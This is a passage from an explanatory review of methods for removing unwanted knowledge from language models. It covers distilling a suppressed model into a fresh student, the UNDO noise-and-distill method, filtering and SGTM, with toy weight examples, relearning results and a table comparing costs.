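and the network learns it only if this exceeds some threshold. With β = 10 and a threshold of 0.2, a share just above 2% is enough. Without early exposure, the network has to adapt to music by changing features that other subjects also use, and the chemistry training overwrites those changes. A feature specific to music receives no gradient from chemistry and survives.

Feng and colleagues studied only abilities that a developer wants to keep. But if unwanted abilities behave the same way, a little exposure during pretraining may be enough to give them features of their own, which later training on other subjects would not change.

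### Copying only the behaviour

A developer with a finished model can train a new network to imitate it. Lee and colleagues, who trained the English and Korean models described earlier, first apply an ordinary unlearning method to the finished model. They then train a randomly initialized student to reproduce the suppressed model's output probabilities on unlabelled text.

The example with two weights shows why this can work. In the suppressed model, which is the teacher, w₁ is 1, while w₂ and w₃ cancel at 0.5 and −0.5. A student that starts with all three weights at zero learns w₁ = 1. Training leaves its other two weights at zero because x₂ has no effect on the teacher's outputs. Deleting w₃ restores part of the x₂ signal in the teacher but changes nothing in the student.

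Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it. They call this method UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). The student starts from

(1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random weights

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and no noise, the three weights in the example shrink to 0.4, 0.2 and −0.2. Imitating the teacher brings w₁ back up to 1 but leaves the other two where they are, so deleting w₃ would now restore only 0.2 of the x₂ signal, down from 0.5. A larger α leaves less of the hidden computation but makes the repair longer.

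In small models, the strongest setting made Korean, or multiplication and division, about as hard to relearn as in a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining required. The unlearning step needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it.

The student also copies any abilities that still show in the teacher's outputs. In the arithmetic test, one unlearning method left a teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. Another method, RMU, left its teacher with 62% and 6.8%, and the student trained from that teacher was less resistant to relearning.

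The results were weaker for Gemma 2 2B, an existing model with about 2 billion parameters. UNDO made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the score on a broad knowledge test by 4.88%, and other methods made a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues used a mild setting and repaired the model with text equal to only 0.015% of its pretraining data. They think a developer with more computing power and the original data would do better, but they haven't shown this.

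### What each option costs

The table compares the options relative to the amount of text needed to retrain a filtered model, which is set to 1. The figures come from different experiments, so they are only a rough guide.

| Option | Extra computing if planned before pretraining | Computing if pretraining is over | Text needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late unlearning with RMU | Not applicable | Very little | About 0.15 |
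| Filtering documents | Under 1% | A new run | 1 |
| SGTM | 5% to 6% | A new run, plus 5% to 6% | About 1 |
| Filtering with suppression steps | About 2% more updates | A new run, plus about 2% | 3 to 20 |
| Unlearning, then UNDO at full strength | Not applicable | 60% to 80% of a new run | About 1 |

If a developer already knows what a model shouldn't learn, filtering it out of the pretraining data is the obvious first step. SGTM is worth the extra resources when the labels are unreliable or filtering would remove too much related knowledge.

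Some restrictions only arise after pretraining, as *Pristine Models* (2026) points out in a study of image generators. Those will still require methods applied after pretraining. For developers who already distil their large models into smaller ones, unlearning first adds little compute, as long as the smaller model learns from the large one after unlearning.

The largest language model that any of these teams pretrained had 6.9 billion parameters, and the effects often changed with size. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression was almost seven times as effective in their largest model as in their smallest, and this trend may or may not continue at larger sizes. A developer of a much larger model should therefore try the chosen method on a series of smaller ones first.
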